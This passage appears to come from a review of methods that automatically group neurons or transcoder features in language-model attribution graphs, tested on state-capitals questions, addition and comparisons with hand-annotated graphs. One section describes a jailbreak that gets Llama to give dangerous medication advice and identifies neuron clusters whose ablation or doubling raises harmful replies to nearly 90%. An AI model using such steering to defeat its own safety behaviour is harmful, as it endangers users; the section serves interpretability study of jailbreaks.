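- Silhouette, which compares each neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
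- Size imbalance, which is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean. Lower is better.
- Opposing pairs, which is the share of neuron pairs within clusters whose contributions have opposite signs for every output token. Lower is better.

Each cell gives the result for 16 clusters and then for 64, on the capitals questions.

| Method | Silhouette | Size imbalance | Opposing pairs |
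|---|---|---|---|
| **Spectral, normalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Simple mean, negatives set to 0 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Simple mean, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| **Spectral, unnormalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Simple mean, negatives set to 0 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
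| Simple mean, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| **Profiles joined into one list** | | | |
| *k*-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward | −0.08 / −0.05 | 3.28 / 5.18 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral | −0.17 / −0.18 | 3.81 / 7.12 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

The three methods in the bottom rows, ordinary spectral clustering, *k*-means and Ward's method (which repeatedly merges the closest pair of clusters), do badly because their clusters are so uneven in size. If one cluster held nearly all the neurons, the size imbalance would be about 3.9 with 16 clusters and 7.9 with 64. Ordinary spectral clustering comes close to both values, so it has hardly divided the neurons. Its share of opposing pairs, 20% to 23%, is therefore roughly the share among all pairs in the circuit. *k*-means and Ward's method are only somewhat better, at 10% to 15%.

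ADAG's combination has the lowest or joint lowest share of opposing pairs at both settings and keeps the clusters balanced. But the choice of Laplacian seems to matter more than the harmonic mean. With 64 clusters, switching from the normalised to the unnormalised Laplacian raises the share of opposing pairs from 0.0% to 11.7%, while switching to the simple mean with negatives set to 0 raises it only to 0.5%. That simple mean also has a similar size imbalance and a slightly lower silhouette. However, it divides by the total number of prompts instead of the number that the two neurons share, so the comparison may understate or overstate the value of the harmonic mean.

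The silhouettes are all low. A value of 0.19 means that a typical neuron is only about a fifth closer to its own cluster than to the nearest alternative, and 0.07 means it is barely closer. These scores are computed from the same profiles used for clustering, so if anything they should overstate how well the clusters are separated. The neurons in the capitals circuits probably vary gradually, and many of the boundaries between clusters are somewhat arbitrary. With 64 clusters, a method using the unnormalised Laplacian reaches a higher silhouette (0.27), but its clusters are very uneven and 5.2% of pairs oppose each other.

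The measure of opposing pairs also misses some conflicts, because it counts a pair only if the two neurons' signs differ for every output token. Two neurons with opposite signs for "Austin" but the same sign for "The" don't count. Even with a share of 0.0%, a cluster can therefore contain neurons that push the answer in different directions, which would weaken the effect of steering the whole cluster.

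### Labelling the clusters

ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in each cluster and describes the inputs and outputs separately. For inputs, a fine-tuned version of Llama reads the prompts with the most influential tokens marked and proposes descriptions. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads each prompt with scores from −10 to 10 for the candidate tokens. A second model tries to predict the scores from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, then condenses both descriptions into a label of one to three words. A label like "not[southern capitals]" means the cluster suppresses those tokens.

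On hand-built groups, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as an expert's for inputs and better for outputs. The descriptions of ADAG's own clusters are more uneven. Claude's output descriptions are mostly specific, such as one of a cluster that promotes "Honolulu" and the tokens that lead to it, but several of the input descriptions are close to nonsense. One attributes a North Carolina cluster to "mustacheardownloader", and another describes a cluster for multi-word capitals as responding to mentions of Cleveland.

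The short labels also vary. Arora and colleagues list the clusters twice in their appendix, apparently from separate runs of the labelling step, and the names often differ. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. Cluster 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. A reader would expect different things from a graph depending on which label it showed, even though the cluster contained the same neurons.

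### Steering the clusters on state capitals

To test the clusters, the researchers ablated them one at a time and recorded the model's most likely next tokens. They used a chat version of the Dallas question in which the model's reply already begins with "Answer:". Without steering, Llama continues with "Austin" 96.5% of the time.

| Ablated cluster | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
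| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model names the state instead of its capital, as an analyst would predict from the label. Without "Dallas Texas", the model shifts towards other states and capitals. Without "not[southern capitals]", which seems to suppress the answer, the odds of "Austin" against everything else rise from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1. The probability of "Austin" rises only slightly because it was already near 100%.

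The results agree with Arora and colleagues' earlier experiments on hand-picked neurons. They found a neuron in layer 23 that responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. By scaling its activation between 0 and 2 times the original, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. In some clusters, one neuron may therefore account for much of the effect.

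The ADAG researchers ran no control with random neurons, which matters because in Birardi and Paulo's tests, steering random features often removed the original answer too. But most of ADAG's clusters act as an informal control. Of the 25 clusters the researchers ablated on the Dallas question, 21 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points, so disrupting an arbitrary group of neurons in this circuit evidently doesn't remove the answer. It would still be useful to know whether the clusters with larger effects are simply the ones with the most attribution.

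The "Dallas Texas" cluster causes a larger problem for interpretation. Hand-built graphs have one group for the city and one for the state, and the edge between them represents the first step of the reasoning. ADAG puts both in one supernode, so its graph can't show this step. Most of the other place clusters, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Alaska Anchorage", also pair a city with its state. This probably results from the dataset, which has 50 questions and apparently one city for each state. Within a question, neurons for the city and neurons for the state depend on the same word and promote the same answers.

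The steering results for two other questions are more mixed. On a question about California, ablating "capital city first token" changes the answer from "Sacramento" to "California" (87.1%), as expected. Ablating "Los Angeles California" has little effect, and "Sacramento" stays at 89.1%. On a question about Georgia, the model already tends to answer with the state. Most ablations leave "Georgia" at around 63% and "Atlanta" at around 34%, and ablating "capital city first token" raises "Georgia" to 96.5%.

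This question is also a harder test of the labels, because the answer's probability isn't near 100%. Ablating "state name bias" cuts "Georgia" to 34.0% and makes "Atlanta" the top answer, as the label predicts. On the California question, ablating the same cluster lowers "Sacramento" to 74.2% and raises "Los" to 14.6%, which is unexpected given the label. Judging by its label, ablating "not[direct capital answers]" should make "Atlanta" more likely, but it cuts "Atlanta" to 15.9% and raises "Georgia" to 80.9%. According to the cluster's longer description, its neurons suppress state names as well as capitals, which explains the discrepancy. The researchers' short label leaves out the state names.

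### The same experiment in Qwen3 32B

Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba. Qwen normally puts its answer in bold, so they started its reply with the formatting marks for bold text as well as "Answer:". They had no fine-tuned describer for this model, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the input descriptions.

The researchers describe the resulting Dallas circuit as cleaner than Llama's, even though the model has many more neurons. It has a broad cluster for capitals, clusters for particular states, and a cluster that suppresses state names. Of the 16 clusters that they ablated, 14 left "Austin" at 99.2% or more, and two had large effects:

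- Ablating "Austin Dallas capital" cut "Austin" to 2.6%. The most likely tokens became "O" (66.0%), "S" (16.7%) and "Sac" (11.5%), which look like the beginnings of other capitals such as Oklahoma City and Sacramento.
- Ablating "Sacramento S-capitals" cut "Austin" to 1.0%. The most likely token became a formatting mark (59.8%), followed by "City" (19.3%) and "Dallas" (13.3%).

The "Austin Dallas capital" cluster has an effect similar to that of "Dallas Texas" in Llama, but much stronger. Finding a state-specific group in a model four times the size is encouraging. The other cluster is the most important supernode in the graph, but its label is misleading, and a reader who saw only the label would probably have ignored it. The researchers interpret it as the broad capitals group. The steering result supports this interpretation, since a group specific to Sacramento would hardly matter for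 a question about Dallas.

Ablating the "not[state name tokens]" cluster raised the probability of "Texas" from close to zero to 0.7%, a tiny change in the predicted direction. Qwen is so confident on this question that the effects of weaker clusters are hard to see, so a prompt with a less certain answer would be a better test.

### A test on harmful medical advice

State capitals are a useful check because researchers already know roughly what the circuit looks like. To test whether ADAG can help with a circuit nobody has analysed, Arora and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do. An earlier automated search had found that a message from a hurried user about leftover medication could lead Llama to give dangerous advice. That study tested about 150 variations of the message, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%.

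ADAG traced a circuit for each variation and sorted 417 neurons into 20 clusters. The researchers then steered each cluster on the original message, once by ablating it and once by doubling its activations. They generated 50 replies under each setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each gave harmful advice and whether it was readable English. Without steering, 28% of replies were harmful. The earlier study reported 5.5% for the same message but used a different judge, so the figures aren't comparable.

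| Cluster | Neurons | Correlation with harmful replies | Harmful when ablated | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 28% | 28% |
| C3, "pills safety redirect" | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| C9, triggered by a critical word in the message | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| C16, "urgent medication reminders" | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| C8, "medication safety deflection" | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
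| C1, "unsafe pill advice framing" | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |
| C10, "safety refusal trigger" | 22 | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |

The correlation compares a cluster's attribution with the success rate reported for each variation of the message. For C3 and C9, the correlation and the steering results agree. Variations in which C3 has more attribution are less likely to succeed, and removing its 13 neurons triples the rate of harmful replies. The opposite holds for C9, and doubling it raises the rate to 90%. The best evidence that ADAG's clusters can be useful in practice is that it found two small groups of neurons with such large effects without any hypothesis about how the jailbreak worked.

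The result for C3 needs a small correction. The judge found 21% of the replies unreadable when C3 was ablated, compared with 5% without steering. Since 88% and 21% add up to more than 100%, some replies must have counted as both harmful and unreadable.

C16 appears to work differently from either. Its neurons act mainly on the last token before the reply begins, and the researchers think they are responsible for following instructions in general. Ablating C16 removes harmful replies completely, which could be either because C16 causes the jailbreak or because the model no longer answers the user's question. The judge would count an irrelevant reply as safe, and the check for readable English, which found none of these replies unreadable, doesn't detect irrelevance. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have steered C16 on harmless requests and checked whether the model still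 answered them. The cluster's name doesn't help, because it is "urgent medication reminders" in the results table and "medical pronouns" in the text.

Ablating C8 also gives 0%, with no unreadable replies, and the researchers don't explain this result. C8's label and negative correlation suggest that it protects against harmful advice, so removing it should have led to more of it. C8 may be another cluster that the model needs in order to respond at all.

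Across all 20 clusters, correlation is a poor guide to the effect of steering. If the correlations reflected causal effects, doubling a positively correlated cluster should give a higher rate of harmful advice than ablating it, and doubling a negatively correlated one should give a lower rate. This holds for 11 of the 20 clusters, about what chance would give. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, about six points for each rate, but the prediction does no better among the ten clusters whose two rates differ by at least 18 points, holding for five of them.

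The cluster labels are also unreliable. Doubling "safety refusal trigger" raises the harmful rate to 66%, and ablating "unsafe pill advice framing" raises it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. One likely reason is that the program traces only the first token of the reply, so a cluster's output contributions reflect only how the reply might start. A reply that begins with sympathy or a caution can still end in dangerous advice.

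Steering may also raise the harmful rate on this message whichever neurons it targets. The rate rose above 28% in 13 of the 20 ablations and 17 of the 20 doublings, which suggests a general effect if the unsteered rate is accurate. Steering random sets of the same number of neurons would show how much of each effect is specific to the cluster. Without that control, C3 and C9 are still convincing because their effects are so large, but a rise to 40% or 50% from any other cluster is weak evidence that the cluster itself matters.

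## Addition, where descriptive labels are too coarse

On the Dallas prompt, a descriptive label usually gives a fair idea of a feature's role. For example, a feature labelled "Texas" helps the model answer a question about Texas. Labels are less informative for addition. Dozens of features fire after the same numbers and could all be labelled "numbers" or "arithmetic", yet some respond to the rough size of the answer and others only to its last digit. Researchers also know in unusual detail how models add, so addition is a good test of whether automatic groups match the mechanism.

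The idea that models add with many narrow rules goes back to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues. In their "bag of heuristics", each neuron follows a limited rule about the inputs or the result, and the neurons' combined effect produces the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". They classified it under two rules, one for a pattern in the result and one for results between 4 and 6.

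Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules among the transcoder features of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how the features connect, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=" as their example.

### Plots over all pairs of addends

To label the features, they ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99. They then plotted each feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid, with one addend on each axis. Within this set of problems, the plot is a complete description of when the feature fires. Its shape shows what kind of rule the feature follows:

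| Shape on the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| A stripe along one row or column | a particular number as one addend |
| A thin diagonal | an exact sum |
| A broad diagonal band | an approximate sum |
| Parallel diagonals ten apart | sums with a particular last digit |
| A grid of points ten apart | a particular pair of last digits |

These differences are easy to miss in example texts. Suppose a feature's top examples are 36+59, 46+49 and 16+79. All three sum to 95, and in each the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. The feature could respond to a sum of 95 or to the pair of last digits. To tell which, an analyst needs problems like 35+60, which has the same sum but different last digits, and 26+39, which has the same last digits but a different sum. The plot includes both, and it also shows where the feature is inactive, which a list of top examples does not.

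### Working out 36 + 59

Features on the two numbers respond to different properties. For 36, there are features for the number itself, for numbers ending in 6, and for numbers around 30. These features feed three paths.

One path handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table feature and write as _6 + _9. The lookup table feature then activates features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one with low precision and one with moderate, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The estimate is off by 3, but it is close enough because 95 is the only number ending in 5 near 92. Features that combine the two results respond to sums ending in 95 and promote the answer.

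The lookup step is there because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two addends. Its input, before the threshold, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second plus a constant:

$$f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If 1+4 and 2+3 both push the feature over its threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must do so too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. But a feature can detect a *pair* of properties in one step if its threshold is too high for either property alone. A later feature can then combine several pairs. For sums ending in 5, there are ten such pairs, including 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and 0 and 5.

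Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activations of one group at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By that logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation between the paths is better supported, because reversing the features for rough size suppressed the size estimate without affecting the last-digit path.

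If one supernode called "adding numbers" contained both paths, suppressing it would disturb the size and the last digit of the answer at once, so these experiments would be impossible to run. The graph would also give no reason to expect an answer like 98.

The connections also hold beyond one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections made sense given the plots, with addend features feeding lookup features, which fed sum features. Hardly any features represented the full answer before the last few layers.

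### Later work on how models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark start from how models represent numbers instead of from individual features. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix, which combines position along a line with position around several circles. They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, like the hand of a clock. Position on the circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, so the account fits the separate last-digit path. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, but they also found important features that the circles don't describe, such as ones for sums that begin with 9.

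*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that use such periodic representations to compute sums. The model also seems to use its addition circuit on questions that don't look like arithmetic. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, when the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds a small core of neurons that works on written sums, code and word problems, while less important neurons are more specific to one format.

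Because of this reuse, a method that groups features by topic could split a single mechanism into "months" and "arithmetic" if the mechanism's example texts came from different contexts. Such a method can also merge different mechanisms because both involve numbers.

### Groups based on feature descriptions

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to sort written feature descriptions into groups. To check whether this method would find the two kinds of path, they ran it on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers in Gemma-2-2B. They show the graphs for two of these sums, 114+405 and 60+90.

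Some supernodes in these graphs name tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and groups for the digits 1 and 4. Others are about numbers in general, including "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'". None describes the size of the sum, a pair of digits or a carry. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 supernodes into four categories:

| What the name describes | Supernodes | Share |
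|---|---|---|
| A token in the text | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The names probably reflect the evidence behind the descriptions. GPT-5 mini writes each description from five texts in which the feature fires strongly. On the web, numbers often appear in dates and prices, and a plus sign after a number often means "at least". The instructions require group names to come from the members' descriptions, so if no description mentions a step in the calculation, no group can be named after one. A group like "digit tokens" can then include any feature that fires on digits, whether it affects the size of the answer or its last digit.

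Even so, the groups score well on automated tests of coherence. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, a language model given a group's description and ten feature descriptions picked the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time (chance is 10%). It also matched text excerpts to groups with 70% accuracy (chance is 50%). Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group of features that all fire on plus signs is coherent but explains almost nothing about the answer.

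The experiment is less decisive about the grouping itself because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. The two graphs therefore explain only the first digit of each answer, the 5 of 519 and the 1 of 150. The last digits of the addends don't affect either digit, since they produce no carry that reaches the front. The last-digit path found in Claude, which can produce a two-digit answer in one step, may therefore be weak or absent in these graphs. Size should still matter, but no group in either graph is labeled for it.

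The language model also judged only the groups' names. A group called "say a number" might contain only features for the approximate size of the sum, which would make it a good group with a poor name. Telling bad groups from bad names would require looking at the members, ideally with plots over the addends. The experiment has no hand-built version of these graphs, so it is unclear how much of Claude's structure an analyst would find in Gemma's transcoder features. Two of the 15 hand-annotated reference prompts are sums (2+1 and 3+5), but the paper's side-by-side comparisons don't include them.

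### Clusters based on attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues applied ADAG, which clusters neurons by the tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect, to the same 10,000 two-digit sums. Tracing all the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct took about six hours on four GPUs. They examined 18+24 in detail, and its circuit includes 57 of the 256 clusters.

The labels describe the arithmetic much more closely than Gemma's did. Eleven of the 57 refer to an approximate sum, such as "sums near 42" or "not[sums near 20]", and two refer to even sums. But 25 contain "correct" or "correctness", as in "correct diverse addition" and "correct arithmetic". These labels indicate that a cluster promotes the right answer, but not how. Four clusters share the label "not[correct sums]". None of the labels mentions a pair of last digits, such as the 8 and 4 that determine the final 2 here.

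Arora and colleagues also plotted each cluster's attribution over all pairs of addends, and the plots are more informative than the labels. The "sums near 42" cluster is active when the sum is around 40 or around 140, so it responds at least roughly to the last two digits of the sum, which its label doesn't convey. Another cluster, "correct even operand sums", is active when the sum is even. They see these clusters as the bag of heuristics, found without supervision.

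The steering results are weaker. Neither ablating a cluster nor doubling its activations changed the top answer. In most ablations, "42" kept a probability of 90% to 94%, and nearly all the remaining probability went to "18", the first number in the question. The table shows a few of the more interesting cases.

| Ablated cluster | Probability of 42 | Probability of 18 | Other answers above 0.5% |
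|---|---|---|---|
| "correct even operand sums" | 81% | 14% | 41 (3%) and 43 (2%) |
| "correct even sums" | 74% | 17% | 40 (8%) and 44 (1%) |
| "sums near 42" | 94% | 5% | none |
| "first operand echo" | 75% | 24% | none |
| "correct large addition" | 70% | 29% | none |

The two clusters for even sums have almost the same label, but ablating them causes different errors. Without "correct even operand sums", the model gives some probability to 41 and 43, so it is less certain that the answer is even. Without "correct even sums", the errors are 40 and 44, which are still even but off by two. A person or language model sorting by label would probably merge these clusters, but ADAG kept them separate. This evidence comes from a single sum and small probabilities, but it is the best sign in this experiment that profiles can separate features that descriptions would not.

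Other labels are misleading. Ablating "first operand echo" makes the model more likely to repeat 18, and doubling it almost eliminates that error, the opposite of what its name suggests. Ablating "sums near 42" hardly changes anything, although its label matches the answer exactly.

The small effects may mean that many clusters overlap in function, so the others compensate when one is missing. The 256 clusters may also divide each path too finely. Ablating all the clusters for approximate size together, and separately all those for the last digit, would more closely match the experiment on Claude. The interventions also differ in strength, since Ameisen and colleagues reversed activations rather than setting them to zero or doubling them.

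### Which evidence separates the paths

Input attributions can't distinguish the last-digit path from the size paths on a single sum. Llama reads a number like 18 as one token, so the number's last digit and size both come from the same token. A neuron for "ends in 8" and a neuron for "about 20" can therefore have identical input attributions. Separating them within one prompt requires information from the output side.

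Output effects are more useful when the model writes whole numbers as single tokens. In Claude, the _6 + _9 feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5, and the features for rough size promote numbers in the matching range. Gemma writes single digits, so a feature that promotes "5" could be promoting a first digit or a last one, and the list of promoted tokens doesn't show which.

ADAG uses only part of this evidence because it measures effects on the five likeliest outputs. For 18+24, these are typically 42, 18, 24 and two other numbers, such as 38 and 22. A neuron for sums ending in 2 should raise 42 and 22, while one for sums around 40 should raise 42 and 38, so distinguishing them depends on the effects on 22 and 38, which are both unlikely answers.

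ADAG's similarity score also skips prompts where only one of two neurons appears, though these sums are the most useful in the plots for telling neurons apart. For example, 18+64 should involve a neuron for sums ending in 2 but not one for sums near 42, yet it wouldn't lower their score. The plots over addends include such sums, but Arora and colleagues made the plots after the clustering, to inspect the result.

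A program could instead group features by their activations on all 10,000 sums. Arora and colleagues mention raw activations as one of several kinds of evidence that ADAG could add. Collecting these activations would probably be feasible, since the tracing took six hours. GPT-5 mini could also receive a summary of each plot in place of the five web texts. This would test Patel and colleagues' view that describing features and then grouping the descriptions can still work for arithmetic.

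The approach requires listing every input, which is possible for two-digit sums because the set is small, but not for questions about cities and states. Birardi and Paulo's four or five probe prompts sample only a few of the countless ways such questions can vary. A handful of probes would work for addition only if they included pairs like 35+60 and 26+39, so whoever writes the probes would already have to suspect the difference.

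## Automatic groups compared with hand-built ones

Researchers already knew roughly how the model does addition, so they could check the groups against that. For most prompts, the closest substitute for that knowledge is a graph that a person has annotated. Patel and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo, and Arora and colleagues all compare their methods with human work, but each comparison covers something different.

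| Comparison | Material | What differs between the human and automatic versions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 15 graphs, Gemma-2-2B, single-layer transcoders | the choice of features and their division into groups | whether a language model can recognise a group's members |
| Birardi and Paulo | the Dallas graph, Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoder | the choice of features and their division into groups | completeness, replacement and entity swaps |
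| Arora and colleagues | the Texas circuit, Llama 3.1 8B, MLP neurons | only the written descriptions, since the groups are the same | how well a description predicts the group's attributions |

### Recognising a group's members

Patel and colleagues first generate a new description for every group, human or automatic. A language model describes each feature in the group, and a second call condenses these descriptions into one for the whole group. Ignoring the group names that the human annotators chose means both kinds of group are described in the same way, but it also discards whatever the annotators expressed in those names.

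A judge model then takes two tests. In feature detection, it reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions, only one of them for a member of the group, and picks the best match. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For a group described as "Texas and its cities", the judge should pick "Texas (state)" over nine descriptions of unrelated features.

In text detection, the judge reads ten excerpts with the activating words marked. Five of the excerpts activate members of the group, and the judge must pick them. Random guessing would find half of the five on average.

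Patel and colleagues run each question with five random seeds. They average over the groups in each graph and then over the 15 graphs, so each graph counts equally. The main scores leave out groups with a single member. Most of the automatic runs in the table below included only the features with the most influence on the output.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Features per group |
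|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, top 150 | 82.8% | 84.2% | 68.1 | 9.4 |
| Automatic, top 200 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 11.6 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

Automatic and hand-built groups both do far better than random ones, so neither kind is arbitrary. Random groups still score above chance on feature detection, probably because the description of a mixed group mentions some of its members' topics.

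The automatic groups lead by 14 to 27 percentage points on feature detection, but there is hardly any difference on text detection. GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions and formed the automatic groups, so it might favour those groups as a judge. To check this, Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Judge | Feature detection, human | Feature detection, automatic | Text detection, human | Text detection, automatic |
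|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% | 93.4% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 93.3% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

The automatic groups keep their lead in feature detection when the judge changes, but they lose their small lead in text detection, where the human groups score slightly higher with both of the other judges. The human groups also score slightly higher in text detection with GPT-5 mini as the judge when only groups of at least four features count (82.9% against 81.8%). Patel and colleagues conclude that their groups are as interpretable as human ones or slightly more so on both tests, but the text detection results support only the claim that the two are about equal.

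The paper gives no error bars, but the effect of the refinement phase suggests how noisy the scores are. Refinement raised the feature detection score by about a point in three of the five settings and lowered it by 1.3 points in the other two (the top 50 and top 200 features), though the paper describes the effect as a small, consistent improvement. Differences of one or two points in these tables probably mean little.

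### Where the gap in feature detection comes from

Some of the gap comes from the wrong options, or distractors, in each question. Patel and colleagues draw these from the ungrouped features in the same graph. When the method processes the whole graph, the ungrouped features are those that GPT-5 mini classified as fitting no group, so they are easy to rule out as distractors. A human annotator who groups 34 of about 585 features leaves some 550 ungrouped. If five of the 34 are Texas features, there may be twenty more among the 550. When one of those is a distractor, the judge has two good answers, but only one is scored as correct.

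The automatic runs on fewer features have the same problem, assuming that their distractors can include features GPT-5 mini never saw. We can roughly estimate the effect from the average group size, which is about 26 features in the full run and 4 in the top-50 run. If both runs find similar concepts, about 22 features that fit a typical top-50 group remain among the 558 ungrouped ones. At least one of them would then appear among nine random distractors 31% of the time. If the judge picks the wrong feature in half of those cases, the score falls by about 15 points, from 93% to 78%. The reported score is 80.8%. For the runs on 100 to 200 features, the same calculation gives 79% to 81%, and the reported scores are 82% to 83%.

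The estimate treats all groups as equally large, so the close fit is partly luck. But easier distractors can account for most of the jump from about 82% to 93%, and the groups in the full run needn't be any better. The human groups are similar in size to those in the top-50 run and are tested against roughly the same distractors, so the fairer comparison is 66.6% against 80.8%, and the distractors don't explain that gap.

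A more likely explanation is that feature detection favors the way GPT-5 mini formed the groups. GPT-5 mini puts features together because their descriptions are alike, and the test checks whether one member's description resembles a summary of the others. Human analysts also look at edges and output effects, and they accept members whose descriptions fit badly. On this test, a member like the "synergy" feature in Ameisen and colleagues' Michael Jordan group lowers the group's score even if it does the same job in the graph as the other members.

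Text detection depends less on the wording of the descriptions, because the judge matches the group's description against raw text. The human groups do no worse on this test, which fits this explanation. Changing the judge doesn't remove the bias, because the automatic groups still consist of features that GPT-5 mini described in similar words.

The arithmetic graphs are another reason not to read a high score as a sign of better groups. The automatic groups named almost none of the steps in the calculation, yet they scored 87% on feature detection. That is 20 points higher than the human groups scored on the reference graphs, though the prompts are different.

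### The graphs side by side

Patel and colleagues also show eight of the 15 graphs next to the human versions, with automatic groups from the run on the top 100 features. The main steps usually agree. In the graph about Michael Jordan's sport, both versions have a group for basketball. For "Mexico:peso :: US:", both have a group for currency and one for the United States.

Where the two versions differ, the automatic one is usually finer:

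- On the Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, it has a separate group for Spanish-language context.
- On the French one, it has a "say football" group that competes with the right answer.
- On one of two prompts about the season after spring, it has a "say summer" group, while the human annotator used a broader group for seasons and times of year.
- On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separates countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, which the annotator merged into broader groups.

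Finer groups are not always better. The annotator's broader name is more accurate if the features in the "say summer" group promote the names of all four seasons, but the automatic name is more informative if they promote only summer. Steering would help settle this. For example, one could amplify the group in a prompt about a different season and check whether the answer becomes "summer". Patel and colleagues report steering results only for the questions about capitals, which have no human groups.

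The annotator may have noticed the football features and left them out because they don't lead to the answer, so the missing group is also only weak evidence of an oversight.

Patel and colleagues call the eight prompts representative, but all eight are about facts or the meanings of words. The seven they leave out are an acronym, two sums and four sentences where the next word depends on grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet". Grouping by topic should have the most trouble with these seven, especially since some of GPT-5 mini's instructions forbid groups for grammatical patterns. The averages include them, but the paper doesn't give scores for individual graphs.

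### Coverage of the Dallas graph

Birardi and Paulo compare their groups with the public Dallas graph on Neuronpedia, where a human annotator pinned 21 features (22 according to the appendix).

| Dallas graph | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The automatic version has higher scores, but it also has 22 times as many features. Ungrouped features count as unexplained in both scores, so pinning more features usually raises the scores.

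Suppose the output gets 40% of its input from feature F and 60% from feature G. F gets all its input from the prompt, while G gets half from the prompt and half from an error node. If an analyst pins only F, all input through G counts as unexplained, so the replacement score is 0.4 and completeness is (0.4 + 0.4) / 1.4 = 0.57. If the analyst also pins G, replacement rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and completeness to (1 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.85, although the analyst has learned nothing new about how F and G work. Pinning another feature can occasionally lower completeness, when that feature gets most of its own input from unexplained nodes, but it practically never lowers replacement. Putting all 1,182 features of the Dallas graph in one group would give a replacement score of at least 0.53.

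The hand-built groups capture much more influence per feature. Their 21 features account for 0.30 of the influence from prompt to output, while the automatic groups use 437 more features to add 0.23. This is expected because an annotator picks the most important features first, and each additional one matters less. A useful comparison would use the same number of features for both, for example by scoring the 21 most influential features from the automatic groups.

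### Swapping other states for Texas

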